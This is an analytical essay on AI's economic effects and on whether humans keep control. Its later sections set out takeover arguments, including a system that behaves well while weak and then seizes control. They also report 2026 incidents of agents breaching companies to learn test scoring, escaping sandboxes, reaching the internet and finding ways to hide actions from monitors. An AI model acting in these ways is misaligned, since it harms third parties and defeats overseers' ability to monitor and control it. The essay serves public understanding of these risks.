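Services that people value because another person provides them are probably the best candidates for work that humans will keep. The jobs left for horses, such as racing and pony rides, mostly require an actual horse. Brynjolfsson and McAfee give plays, sport, teaching and therapy as human examples. Restrepo argues that AI could in principle do this kind of work too, because an AI therapist with unlimited time and expert knowledge might make up for not being human. But he thinks the computing power might cost too much, so hospitality, live performance and entertainment may stay with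 people. His claim about therapists is plausible when patients mainly want to get better, but the same reasoning fails when people want to watch a human, as at a chess tournament, where spectators still watch people although computers play far better.

Such demand could support high average wages if it kept pace with income, as in Hanson's 5 per cent case. But it might not support many workers if it were mostly for people like athletes, whom millions can watch at once, rather than nurses, who can each look after only a few patients at a time.

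Automating physical work requires robots as well as AI. In 2015, Brynjolfsson and McAfee wrote that no robot could clear a table as well as a restaurant worker. The wage cap still applies once a robot can do the job. A robot that costs $60,000, lasts three years and works 16 hours a day would cost about $3.40 an hour before energy, repairs and computing. Physical workers are therefore safer while robots remain clumsy, but hardware costs may not protect them for long afterwards.

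Laws can also reserve work for people. Korinek and Suh call jobs such as judge, priest and lawmaker "nostalgic" if society keeps them for people even when machines could do them. Enough such jobs would keep wages growing even after machines could do everything. But there are few judges, and a rule that a person must approve each decision may create little work if machines do the rest. Korinek and Suh also expect pressure to change such rules if machines prove fairer or more accurate.

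A government could instead slow automation throughout the economy. In Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario, a planner who wants to maximise wages starts slowing automation around year 14. Wages then keep rising instead of collapsing, and at first the economy loses little output. Eventually, however, it produces only a small fraction of what it could have. At that point, paying people from the extra output that automation would bring would make them far richer than protecting their jobs.

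Machines may also never master some tasks. Charles Jones, whose growth equation many models of self-improving AI use, reviews the evidence in *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026). He takes seriously the possibility that AI and robots will do every task, but expects faster growth to be delayed by "weak links", the slow tasks that hold back the rest. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI* (2026) summarises the likely effect on growth as modest for a decade or two. In Jones and Tonetti's preliminary model, explosive growth takes decades to arrive even if machines eventually do everything.

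Workers who can do the weak-link tasks would gain in the meantime, because their work would be scarce while other things became cheaper, but other people might not be able to do those tasks. In a version of Korinek and Suh's model where workers differ in skill, a shrinking group of the most skilled earns ever more, while the rest earn only what it costs to have a machine do the same work.

Restrepo finds that the speed of adjustment depends on whether computers or algorithms are in short supply. If AI can already do the work but computers are scarce, companies automate gradually and workers have time to move to other jobs. If computers are plentiful and better algorithms arrive suddenly, workers in whole occupations may lose much of their pay at once. Average wages could follow the same long-run path in both cases, but the sudden change would do far more damage to people in the middle of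 their careers.

### Who owns the machines

When labour's share of income falls, more goes to the owners of machines and other scarce resources. Hanson noted that people could grow much richer while wages fell below subsistence, as long as they owned a fixed fraction of all capital.

Most people own very little capital. Brynjolfsson and McAfee cite the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of a society generally owns little more than 5 per cent of its wealth. If this half also earned half of all wages, which is a generous assumption, and labour's share of total income were 60 per cent, it would receive 32 per cent of that income. If labour's share fell to zero and ownership stayed the same, it would receive 5 per cent. Output would have to grow more than sixfold to keep the poorer half's income from falling.

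Keeping a fixed fraction of capital is also difficult, because owners must be able to afford to reinvest their profits. In an economy that grows by 45 per cent a year, owners who spend all their profits keep their income but soon hold a negligible fraction of the total.

Competition among AI companies affects workers too. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) finds that a monopoly would restrict the use of AI, which would slow the transition. A monopoly could also keep the wage cap higher. If an hour of machine work costs $10 to provide but the only supplier charges $40, workers can still compete at $39. Customers pay more, and the supplier makes $30 on every hour it sells. The best taxes and regulations therefore depend on how competitive the AI industry is.

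Restrepo suggests paying everyone a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing its returns. Alaska already does something similar with oil through its Permanent Fund, which paid each eligible resident $1,884 in 2014. If output grew tenfold, a tenth of it would equal all of today's output, so a modest tax could replace every wage. Under the same model without the tax, people who owned no capital would receive only what they could still earn by working.

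## What output and employment records show so far

If machines were about to take over production, national accounts should show signs of it in advance. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2021) worked out what those signs would be and looked for them in American data. Most were missing, though nearly all his data came from before today's AI systems.

### Six signs of an economic Singularity

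Nordhaus's model has two inputs, labour and "information capital", which is rapidly improving equipment such as computers. If the elasticity of substitution between them is above 1, enough machines can make up for any shortage of workers, and the machines' owners receive a growing share of all income as the machines improve. Once that share is close to 100 per cent, output is nearly proportional to the amount of machinery. Because the economy can turn output into more machinery, better machines then raise the growth rate as well as the level of output.

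If machines become 10 per cent more productive every year, and investment at first adds 6 per cent a year to their number, output grows by about 16 per cent a year. After seven years each machine produces twice as much, so the same rate of saving pays for twice as many new machines, and growth is about 22 per cent. After fourteen years it is 34 per cent. The growth rate rises without limit, but output stays finite at every date, so this is not a finite-time singularity. Nordhaus's threshold for a singularity was growth above 20 per cent a year. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes an economy that reaches infinite output on a definite date because it accumulates data as well as machines.

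Getting to that stage can take a long time. In Nordhaus's main simulation, which uses an elasticity of 1.25, growth takes about 70 years to explode. At that elasticity, capital's share of income rises from 40 to 80 per cent only after the effective amount of capital per worker has grown about 7,800-fold. With an elasticity of 2, a 36-fold increase would be enough. But when Nordhaus reviewed the estimates for capital as a whole, he could not reliably distinguish the elasticity from 1, at which capital's share would not rise.

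The table gives the six tests as they stood in a draft of the paper.

| Sign of an approaching Singularity | What the American data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital substitutes easily for labour (elasticity above 1) | Close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth speeds up | Peaked in the 1950s, about 1 per cent a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Weakly positive |
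| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Falling slowly or flat since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | Rising slowly | Weakly positive |
| Productivity speeds up outside the computer industry | No broad acceleration | Negative |

The sixth test addressed the complaint that official statistics miss much of the benefit of digital technology. If the computers businesses bought were far better than the figures showed, the industries using them should have had unexplained productivity growth.

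The two positive signs were moving slowly. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20 per cent a year when capital's share of income reaches about 80 per cent. If the trend since 2000 continued, that would happen around 2100, give or take twenty years. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* counts four of the six predictions as rejected.

Nordhaus also used data on 89 categories of American consumption since 1929 to test whether consumers move their spending towards whatever gets cheaper fastest. Such a shift would have let fast-improving industries take over the economy through demand alone. Consumers generally did the opposite, though the effect was small.

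In the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one reader objected that Nordhaus relied on a fairly small amount of short-term data and a model with strong assumptions about technology. This objection seems fair. The first test is also weak because an elasticity estimated from past machines may not hold for AI that can do whole jobs. The tests are better evidence that no economic Singularity was under way by 2014 than that none could start before 2100.

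### The American figures for 2026

Productivity growth has recovered since Nordhaus's data ended, but only to its long-run average. In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The 3.6 per cent in the headline is one quarter's growth at an annual rate, and such figures vary a lot from quarter to quarter. Since late 2019, growth has averaged 2.2 per cent a year, up from 1.5 per cent between 2007 and 2019. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts the average since 1947 at 2.1 per cent.

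The fall in labour's share of output is the sign that best supports the Singularity. Labour received 53.0 per cent in the third quarter, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. If capital receives the rest, as Nordhaus assumed, its share is now 47 per cent. At the trend he measured, capital's share would take another 70 years to reach 80 per cent, so his estimate of about 2100 for reaching that level has hardly changed.

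Labour's share has lately fallen much faster than that. According to figures published in September, labour costs per unit of business output rose by 1.4 per cent in the year to mid-2026, while the price of that output rose by 4.7 per cent. This would have cut labour's share by about 1.7 percentage points. At that rate, capital's share would reach 80 per cent in about 19 years. But productivity growth over the same year was ordinary, and a large supply of cheap machine work should lower prices. The fall therefore looks less like an effect of automation than of prices rising faster than pay.

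The latest figures are also provisional. In September the Bureau put labour's share for the second quarter at 52.8 per cent. The third quarter's 53.0 per cent can be a record low only if the Bureau has since revised the earlier figure upwards.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

National totals could miss an effect on a small part of the workforce. The best-known evidence of such an effect comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with over 26 million American workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of ADP's client firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or do, and compared employment at each age.

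Employment records from the firms studied show no widespread loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment at these firms rose by about 6 per cent overall and by about 4 per cent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15 per cent. More experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

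Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing existing staff, and base pay changed little. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where they use it mainly to help with their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge from books more easily than knowledge from experience, and new graduates have mostly book knowledge.

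Some young people who would once have become programmers may have taken less exposed jobs instead, so the 19 per cent is not a count of jobs lost. Suppose each group of occupations starts with 100 young workers, and five move from the exposed group to the less exposed one. The groups then have 95 and 105 workers, a gap of almost 10 per cent, although nobody is out of work.

The choice of firms may also make job losses look worse than they are. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues that a new technology's job losses show up before the jobs it creates, and separates employment at existing firms from employment at new ones. A sample limited to firms that existed in January 2021 includes their job cuts but misses hiring by newer start-ups. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that their findings hold when they let firms enter and leave the sample, but ADP's clients may not be typical of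 new businesses. The gap is also smaller in national surveys, and it shrinks after accounting for how much education each occupation requires.

Freelance work can adjust faster than employment because clients can cut back without dismissing anyone. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a finding that freelance postings for writing and programming fell by about 21 per cent between 2023 and 2025. Postings measure offers of work, but not hours worked or earnings.

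### Remote work and other explanations

It is less clear how much of the gap AI caused. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming said that the fall in junior hiring seems to have begun about six months before ChatGPT came out, and that remote work was a more likely cause. An analysis by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that companies are less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that people can do remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in unemployment among younger workers.

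Remote work could plausibly have this effect because beginners learn by watching colleagues and asking them questions, which is harder from home. Its effect is hard to separate from AI's because jobs that are easy to do at home, such as those that consist of reading and writing on a computer, also tend to be easy to give to a language model.

Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* notes that only 3.7 per cent of American firms reported using AI in September 2023, when recent graduates had already been losing ground for years. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google attributed the Stanford findings to higher interest rates. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has also risen for young people without degrees, although far fewer of them work in occupations exposed to AI. Another part of the series attributes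 much of the weak market for graduates to low hiring overall.

These arguments show that something other than AI was hurting young workers by 2022, but they are less convincing about what has happened since. A poor job market for all young people doesn't explain why those in exposed jobs did worse than others of the same age. Interest rates peaked long before mid-2026, yet the gap kept widening. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the gap remains after they account for remote work and exclude technology firms. They also find that by November 2022 employment in exposed occupations had returned to roughly its pre-pandemic level relative to other jobs. AI probably explains part of the later widening, but the payroll data can't be used to measure how much, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown cause and effect.

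Conversable Economist's *The Job Market for Recent College Graduates* (2026) puts unemployment among recent graduates at a little over 5 per cent. The gap between their rate and that of graduates of all ages seems to be growing, but even if AI caused all of it, the effect on the labour market so far would be modest.

### Why more AI has not meant much more output

One reason for the small effect is that many firms still don't use AI. The Census Bureau's business survey gives the longest record, but the Bureau changed the question in November 2025, so figures from before and after the change aren't directly comparable. A question that covers more kinds of use would raise the share even if no firm changed how it used AI. When the question stayed the same, the share of firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing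 workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026).

In studies cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, almost half of American workers use AI, a much higher share than the business survey gives for firms. The two figures are compatible because the survey counts a corner shop and a large bank as one firm each, and some employees use AI without their employer having decided to adopt it. Neither figure separates firms that have reorganised their work around AI from those where somebody uses it to draft letters.

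Even heavy users of AI may not produce much more of what customers want. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent, but software releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads did not rise to match.

This could happen if coding made up 36 per cent of the work behind a release. If that part became 2.8 times as fast while the rest stayed the same, releases would rise by 30 per cent. Even instant coding would then raise them by only 56 per cent. The rest of the work includes deciding what to build, testing it and getting colleagues to approve it. Other explanations are possible, such as AI tools splitting the same work into more recorded changes. The downloads suggest another limit, since people have only so much time and need for new software.

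The number of lines of code is a poor guide to economic growth, though a company that builds software for its own use does not have to find customers for it.

### A slow technology or the start of a steep curve

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would expect such a record. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products, and adopting those products, which requires people and organisations to change how they work. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned buildings and jobs around many small motors.

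On this view, better models do not remove the main delay, because hospitals, courts and banks still have to work out where AI is reliable and who is responsible when it fails. Ordinary productivity growth, limited adoption and the gap between code written and software released all fit this account. The effects on jobs are concentrated among beginners, which also fits, since a firm can stop hiring juniors without reorganising anything else.

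The same record could also be the start of a much steeper curve. Suppose AI adds 0.1 percentage points to productivity growth this year. If its contribution rises by 0.1 points each year, it will be 0.4 points in the fourth year and 0.8 in the eighth. If it doubles each year, it will be 0.8 points in the fourth year and 12.8 in the eighth. Official estimates of annual productivity growth in American business ranged from 2.0 to 3.0 per cent between early 2025 and mid-2026, so the difference between the two paths would stay within normal variation until about the fifth year.

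Adoption figures are just as ambiguous. The share of firms using AI would take almost ten years to go from 22 to 80 per cent if it kept rising by four points every eight months, but a little over four years if it kept growing by the same percentage every eight months. Electricity is also an imperfect precedent, because AI might help firms put AI to use, whereas a motor could not help redesign the factory. That would shorten the delays Narayanan and Kapoor describe, except where they come from law, trust or the time people need to agree.

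Productivity would be the most useful figure for telling the two apart. Growth that passed 3 per cent and kept rising for several years would be hard to reconcile with slow diffusion, though one good year would prove little. Labour's share of income would be more informative alongside prices and pay. If it fell while productivity grew rapidly and prices stayed low, automation would be a much better explanation than it is for the fall in 2026.

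If firms are going through a normal adjustment, the gap between young workers in exposed and less exposed jobs should level off as new firms and new kinds of entry-level work appear. If machines are taking over whole jobs, the gap should spread to experienced workers, and firms should start dismissing people and cutting pay as well as hiring less.

The earliest evidence may come from software, because programmers adopted AI before most other workers. If releases and downloads began to catch up with coding activity, the slow steps around programming would be holding back output less. The Census Bureau could help by keeping its current question on AI use and adding one about how much of a firm's work AI does. It now counts a firm that uses AI once every two weeks the same as one that could not operate without it.

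## Whether people would keep control, purpose and a future

Citizens could still govern a country that no longer needed most of their work. But writers on the Singularity have also predicted that machines will replace humanity, that people will lose control of important decisions, and that life will lose its purpose once machines do everything better than people can.

### Machines as humanity's successors

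The prediction that machines will replace humanity is older than the computer. In June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler, signed Cellarius. Butler applied the new theory of evolution to machinery. He argued that machines had developed from the lever to the engines of a giant steamship far faster than any animal evolves, and that people kept making them better at regulating themselves. He concluded that people were creating their own successors and would eventually become "the inferior race".

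The letter is partly a joke, and imagines "a fertile union between two steam engines", but it makes a serious point about dependence. Butler expected machines to treat people kindly, much as people treat horses and dogs, because machines needed people to fuel, repair and build them. This protection would last only until machines could reproduce. American horses lost a similar protection when cars and tractors could do their work.

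Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected machines to stop depending on people. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) forecast four generations of robots, with the intelligence of reptiles, then mammals, then primates and, between 2030 and 2040, humans. The last generation could carry out an order as general as "make a smarter robot", and so design its own successors.

In a later book, Moravec compared people with the marsupials of South America, most of which died out within a few thousand years after a land bridge let in competitors from the north. He thought robot companies would compete for energy, materials and space until people could no longer afford them. Governments could protect people, perhaps for a long time, by taxing the robot companies, he thought.

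Bill Joy, a co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted this passage with alarm. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an article for *Wired*, Joy (2000) accepted that intelligent robots might be possible by 2030 and that a robot species could soon follow. He worried most about self-replication, because a robot or engineered organism that copies itself can become many, while a bomb explodes only once.

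Moravec and Joy therefore shared most of an argument:

1. Machines will match human intelligence and then exceed it.
2. They will be able to build better machines without human help.
3. When two species need the same resources, the more capable one usually drives out the other.
4. Laws and taxes may delay this but will probably not prevent it for ever.

Butler accepted the first premise but thought machine reproduction was still very remote.

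The third premise is less convincing for robots than for marsupials, because engineers choose what a robot is for, whereas animals compete on their own behalf. Moravec himself wrote that engineers could build robots to enjoy serving people, and could make obeying the law part of the character of machines that ran companies. Such machines could be far more capable than people without competing with them. The danger would then come from engineers who tried to build in these limits and failed, or who left them out.

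Joy, who had spent his career trying to make software reliable, expected failures and thought people tended to overestimate their ability to design things. He and Moravec also disagreed about what would be lost. Moravec called the machines a possible "worthy successor" and looked forward to intelligence spreading far beyond the Earth. Joy cared about the survival of human beings and did not accept that robots would be their children in any sense.

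Better engineering cannot settle that disagreement, but whether machines have experiences might matter to it. When Joy first heard Kurzweil discuss these ideas, in 1998, the philosopher John Searle objected that robots could not be conscious. If Searle was right, the machines Moravec imagined as our successors could fill the galaxy with intelligence without experiencing anything.

### Merging with machines

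Kurzweil argues that people will merge with their machines, so nobody will be replaced. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky took a similar view in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994), where he imagined people replacing parts of their bodies, extending their brains and creating "mind children" that would think a million times faster. The computer designer Danny Hillis told Joy that such changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them.

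Joy replied that people who downloaded themselves into machines might no longer be themselves, or even human. Gradual change does not remove this worry. Suppose a person adds a machine that does as much thinking as the brain, and its capacity then doubles every year while the brain stays the same. After ten years, the brain does about a thousandth of the thinking, and after twenty about a millionth. The person may never notice being replaced, just as a village that takes in a few newcomers every year may keep its name long after the original families have stopped deciding anything.

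A small part can still direct a large one, as a thermostat sets a building's temperature while using almost none of its energy. The human part could matter in the same way if its decisions guided what the machine did. But waiting for those decisions would slow the machine down. For a machine that thinks a million times faster than the brain, a one-second wait is like eleven and a half days for a person. People whose machines waited less often would have an advantage, so competition would reward people for leaving their brains out of more and more decisions.

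Merging would also create a problem for people who did not want to merge. Moravec thought a person who became an extremely powerful machine, unrestrained by the laws built into robots, could be very dangerous. He proposed letting people on Earth improve their bodies and minds within broad human limits. Anyone who wanted to go further would have to give up their vote, income and legal standing as a human, and leave the planet with enough money to settle in space. The plan assumes the people who stay behind can enforce it against those who have become far more capable.

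### A sudden loss of control

Machines could take control without replacing anyone. In the better-known version of this danger, which Yudkowsky and Bostrom helped to develop, they do so quickly and on purpose. The argument has four steps:

1. A company builds an AI system that can outplan the people who might oppose it.
2. Training has given the system aims that differ from its developers' aims, and their tests have not revealed this.
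3. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more money and computers, and with nobody able to switch the system off. The system therefore has a reason to seek power, whatever it ultimately wants.
4. The system behaves well while it is weak, and takes control once it expects to succeed.

Philosophers call the third step instrumental convergence. Rapid progress makes the sequence more dangerous because developers have less time to test each model before building the next. The first model able to complete the fourth step might then be running inside a company before anyone has examined it properly.

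The third step is harder to establish than it looks. It is a premise of the philosophical paper *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*. In a discussion with a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, the paper's author agreed that "disempowerment" could have been defined more clearly and explained that it mainly meant permanent oppression or extinction. The author added that the possible ambiguity mattered only for the premise about instrumental convergence.

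But the argument depends heavily on that premise. A system that tries to get a little more computing time is seeking power in a weak sense, but this is far from oppressing humanity for ever. An AI assistant told to book a flight could do so more reliably if it owned the airline, but buying the airline would take far more effort than one ticket justifies. The argument is more plausible for systems with open-ended aims, such as maximising profit, and for systems so capable that taking control would be easy.

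Uncertainty about each step also compounds. Someone who gives each of the four steps a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should put the chance of the whole sequence at 24 per cent. That would be an enormous risk, but well short of the near-certainty that some supporters of the argument express.

### A gradual loss of control

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people might also lose control without any machine trying to take it. Governments, companies and cultures serve people partly because people vote, spend money and make demands, and partly because none of them can work without people. A government needs workers who pay taxes, and officials and soldiers who carry out its orders. If AI systems can fill these roles, the government can neglect its citizens without weakening itself.

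If a government gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages, spending on schools and hospitals partly pays for itself, because educated and healthy people earn more. If nearly all its revenue comes from AI companies instead, power stations are a better investment than schools. Citizens can still vote for schools, but they can no longer back up their votes with a strike, because the power stations and the tax office run without their labor.

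The losses could reinforce one another. Whoever controls the machines could pay for political campaigns and for the AI-generated films, news and companions that shape what people want. Changes in culture could then make handing over more decisions seem natural. None of this requires a sudden jump in AI ability. Each step might be sensible, since a minister who follows good advice from an AI system will usually do better than one who ignores it.

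Joy had been troubled by an earlier version of this idea, quoted in one of Kurzweil's books. He learned only after reading it that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician whose bombs had killed three people. Kaczynski argued that people would come to depend on machines for decisions too complex for anyone to understand, until switching the machines off "would amount to suicide". Joy considered Kaczynski criminally insane but thought the argument had some merit.

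Disempowerment may start with competition between people. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for signs of disempowerment in how people use language models, predicts that people will have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with independent AI systems. Those who refuse to delegate decisions to AI would fall behind first, so even people who dislike delegating would have a reason to do it.

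Moravec unintentionally supported the warning with his favourite examples of a comfortable future, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Oil revenue and foreign workers had given most citizens there security without much need for hard work. These states look after their citizens, so a government that does not depend on its people's work will not necessarily neglect them. But they are monarchies, and their citizens have much less control over the government than those of Switzerland, his other example, where most citizens work and pay taxes.

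Petr Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that stories of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out people organising against their own decline. Expectations alone can change events. A sound bank can fail because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Similarly, people who expected machines to gain control might strike, pass laws or fight long before the machines were able to take over. Jedlička calls an upheaval caused by the expectation of a technological Singularity a "social singularity".

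This is a fair criticism of any forecast that treats decline as automatic. But resistance works best while institutions still need the people who resist, and on Kulveit's account that need disappears. A general strike would go from a powerful threat to a very weak one as the share of work done by machines rose from a tenth to nearly all of it. Together, the two arguments suggest that the timing of resistance matters more than whether it happens. Jedlička also does not claim that conflict would end well for the people who started it.

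Tom Davidson makes a different objection in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*. He thinks the convincing versions of the gradual disempowerment story either need AI systems whose aims differ from their owners', or end with a few people holding all the power. If machines do all the work, their owners receive the earnings and can decide which culture to pay for. Presidents and the heads of AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them that they were losing control, and these leaders are few enough to reach an agreement. Davidson guesses that everyone being disempowered while AI systems do what they are meant to is about a tenth as likely as either a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power.

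Defenders of the argument reply that people can keep formal power without real control. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he can't decide how to spend them. An AI system that served the state as an institution, rather than any particular minister, might leave ministers in a similar position. Ownership also depends on the state to enforce it, and people who live entirely on dividends would have no wages to fall back on if the law changed. And culture shapes what owners want, so they might not use their wealth to protect human interests.

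The example of the king helps the argument less than it first appears to, because English kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's side executed Charles I after a civil war, and James II fled the country in 1688. An equally visible struggle over AI would give people time to notice and respond, a point Davidson also makes. He argues that society can put off much of the work on this danger until it is better understood, whereas a coup or a sudden takeover may allow no second attempt.

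Davidson's objection seems strong against the claim that every human would lose power. But it gives most people little reassurance, because he agrees that states may lose their reason to care about citizens whose work they don't need. People without capital or influence would be no better off just because a few thousand humans were still in charge.

Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to machines would always be bad. People are often selfish and make mistakes, and a well-designed system might serve them better than their present leaders do. But that argument holds only if people can check that the system still serves them, and take the decisions back if it doesn't.

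### Purpose without necessary work

Even well-treated people might feel useless. The Futurist (1999) summarised Moravec's forecast as a long and idyllic retirement, with the drawback that humans might have the status of pets or of animals in a nature reserve. Kaczynski imagined a harsher version, in which kindly rulers gave everyone a wholesome hobby and treatment for any dissatisfaction.

Moravec was not worried. He wrote that evolution had prepared people well for idleness, because hunter-gatherers in good places could collect several days' food in an afternoon and spend the rest of their time with children and friends. He considered constant hard work unnatural. He expected people to form "tribes" around shared interests, like the ten million users of the Usenet discussion network in 1993, who could choose from about three thousand groups.

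The philosopher John Danaher also welcomes the end of paid work, arguing in *Automation and Utopia* (2019) that much of it is bad for the people who do it. He is troubled by the automation of everything else. If machines also made scientific discoveries and solved social problems, people would benefit from achievements that were no longer theirs. He proposes that people could find meaning in games and other pursuits with goals they set for themselves.

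In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom argues that sufficiently advanced technology would also remove the practical point of many leisure activities. Nobody would need to exercise if a pill kept people fit, or study if a machine could put the knowledge into their brains. A robot might bring up children better than their parents could. Bostrom suggests that some purposes could survive because they involve a particular person, as when a friend wants you, and not a better singer, to sing at her wedding.

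Chess gives some support to the optimists. Computers have played better than the world champion since the late 1990s, but people still spend years learning the game to beat other people or improve their own play, and even a perfect machine would not make those goals pointless. The same is true of running, although cars are faster.

A medical researcher may enjoy her work mainly because it could save lives, whereas chess players never thought that the world depended on their moves. If a machine would find the treatment sooner, she can continue only as a hobby, and she ought to stop if patients have to wait for her. Games can replace the challenge of such work but not its importance to others. This will matter much more to some people than to others, and many already find most of their purpose in family, friendship, religion or sport.

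The loss of purpose therefore seems less certain and less universal than the loss of control would be. It is also a separate problem, because people could lead absorbing lives full of chess and music under rulers they could not remove.

### Whether people can still stop

If progress were already out of human control, either companies could not stop their own AI systems or nobody could slow the industry as a whole. Events in 2026 tested both possibilities.

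In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. This is a modest example of instrumental convergence, since the agents broke into another company's systems to achieve an aim unrelated to power.

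OpenAI also found out late. The attack ended on 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report. Anthropic had a similar problem on a smaller scale. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April.

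OpenAI and Anthropic then stopped some of their work. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety. At the end of that month, Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. During the pause, the company set teams of agents to try to break out of its research systems. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped their closed environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI said it had found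 no easy way for them to do this while hiding from its monitors. It repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

However, The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards on its released products, but they had not checked the fixes. The company has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity connected with its agents.

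According to Outlook India's summary, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that loss of control becomes possible if AI systems can evade monitoring, pursue long-term plans and resist being shut down, and that current systems could not do these things well enough. The incidents of 2026 show some progress in evading monitoring. They are weaker evidence of long-term planning, because the attack on Hugging Face lasted only days. OpenAI also managed to shut down the training run that went wrong in September. So developers could still switch their systems off, but they did not always know in time that they needed to.

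Slowing the whole industry is harder. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, an agreement among companies on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. Sam Altman agreed, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". But Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators can tell the public how fast a company is moving, as METR later did at Anthropic, but this need not slow the company down.

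Others opposed a slowdown. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg considered an industry-wide slowdown unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

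The pauses were short. OpenAI's two totalled about 25 days, or 7 per cent of a year, and the first covered only part of its training. In late September, Reuters reported that the company had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. By mid-November, OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. A company can evidently give up a product and some time when it is worried enough, but nothing in 2026 showed that the leading companies could stop together for a year, or that a government would make them.

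The same events partly support Jedlička. Fear of what AI might become led executives to call for restraint and companies to interrupt profitable work, which would be surprising if humans were simply declining without resistance. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving", but also that what people do over the next year will have great consequences, which makes sense only if people still have a choice.

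### Does an intelligence explosion make the difference?

Much of the debate about slowing down assumes that the main danger is an intelligence explosion. Noah Smith argued in November that this danger may be a weaker reason to slow down than people think, because if an explosion is possible, a slowdown will only postpone it. Halving the pace of progress might move it from 2032 to 2037, or from 2028 to 2030. Smith argued that only a complete halt would prevent it, and he doesn't believe anyone could arrange one. He also expects AI safety research to fall behind at once if an explosion begins.

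Smith also argues that steady progress would lead to much the same outcome, even without an intelligence explosion. He points out that nobody counts AI's leap in mathematics over the last few years as such an explosion. He expects that, if the present pace continues, AI will surpass people in most fields within a fairly small number of years.

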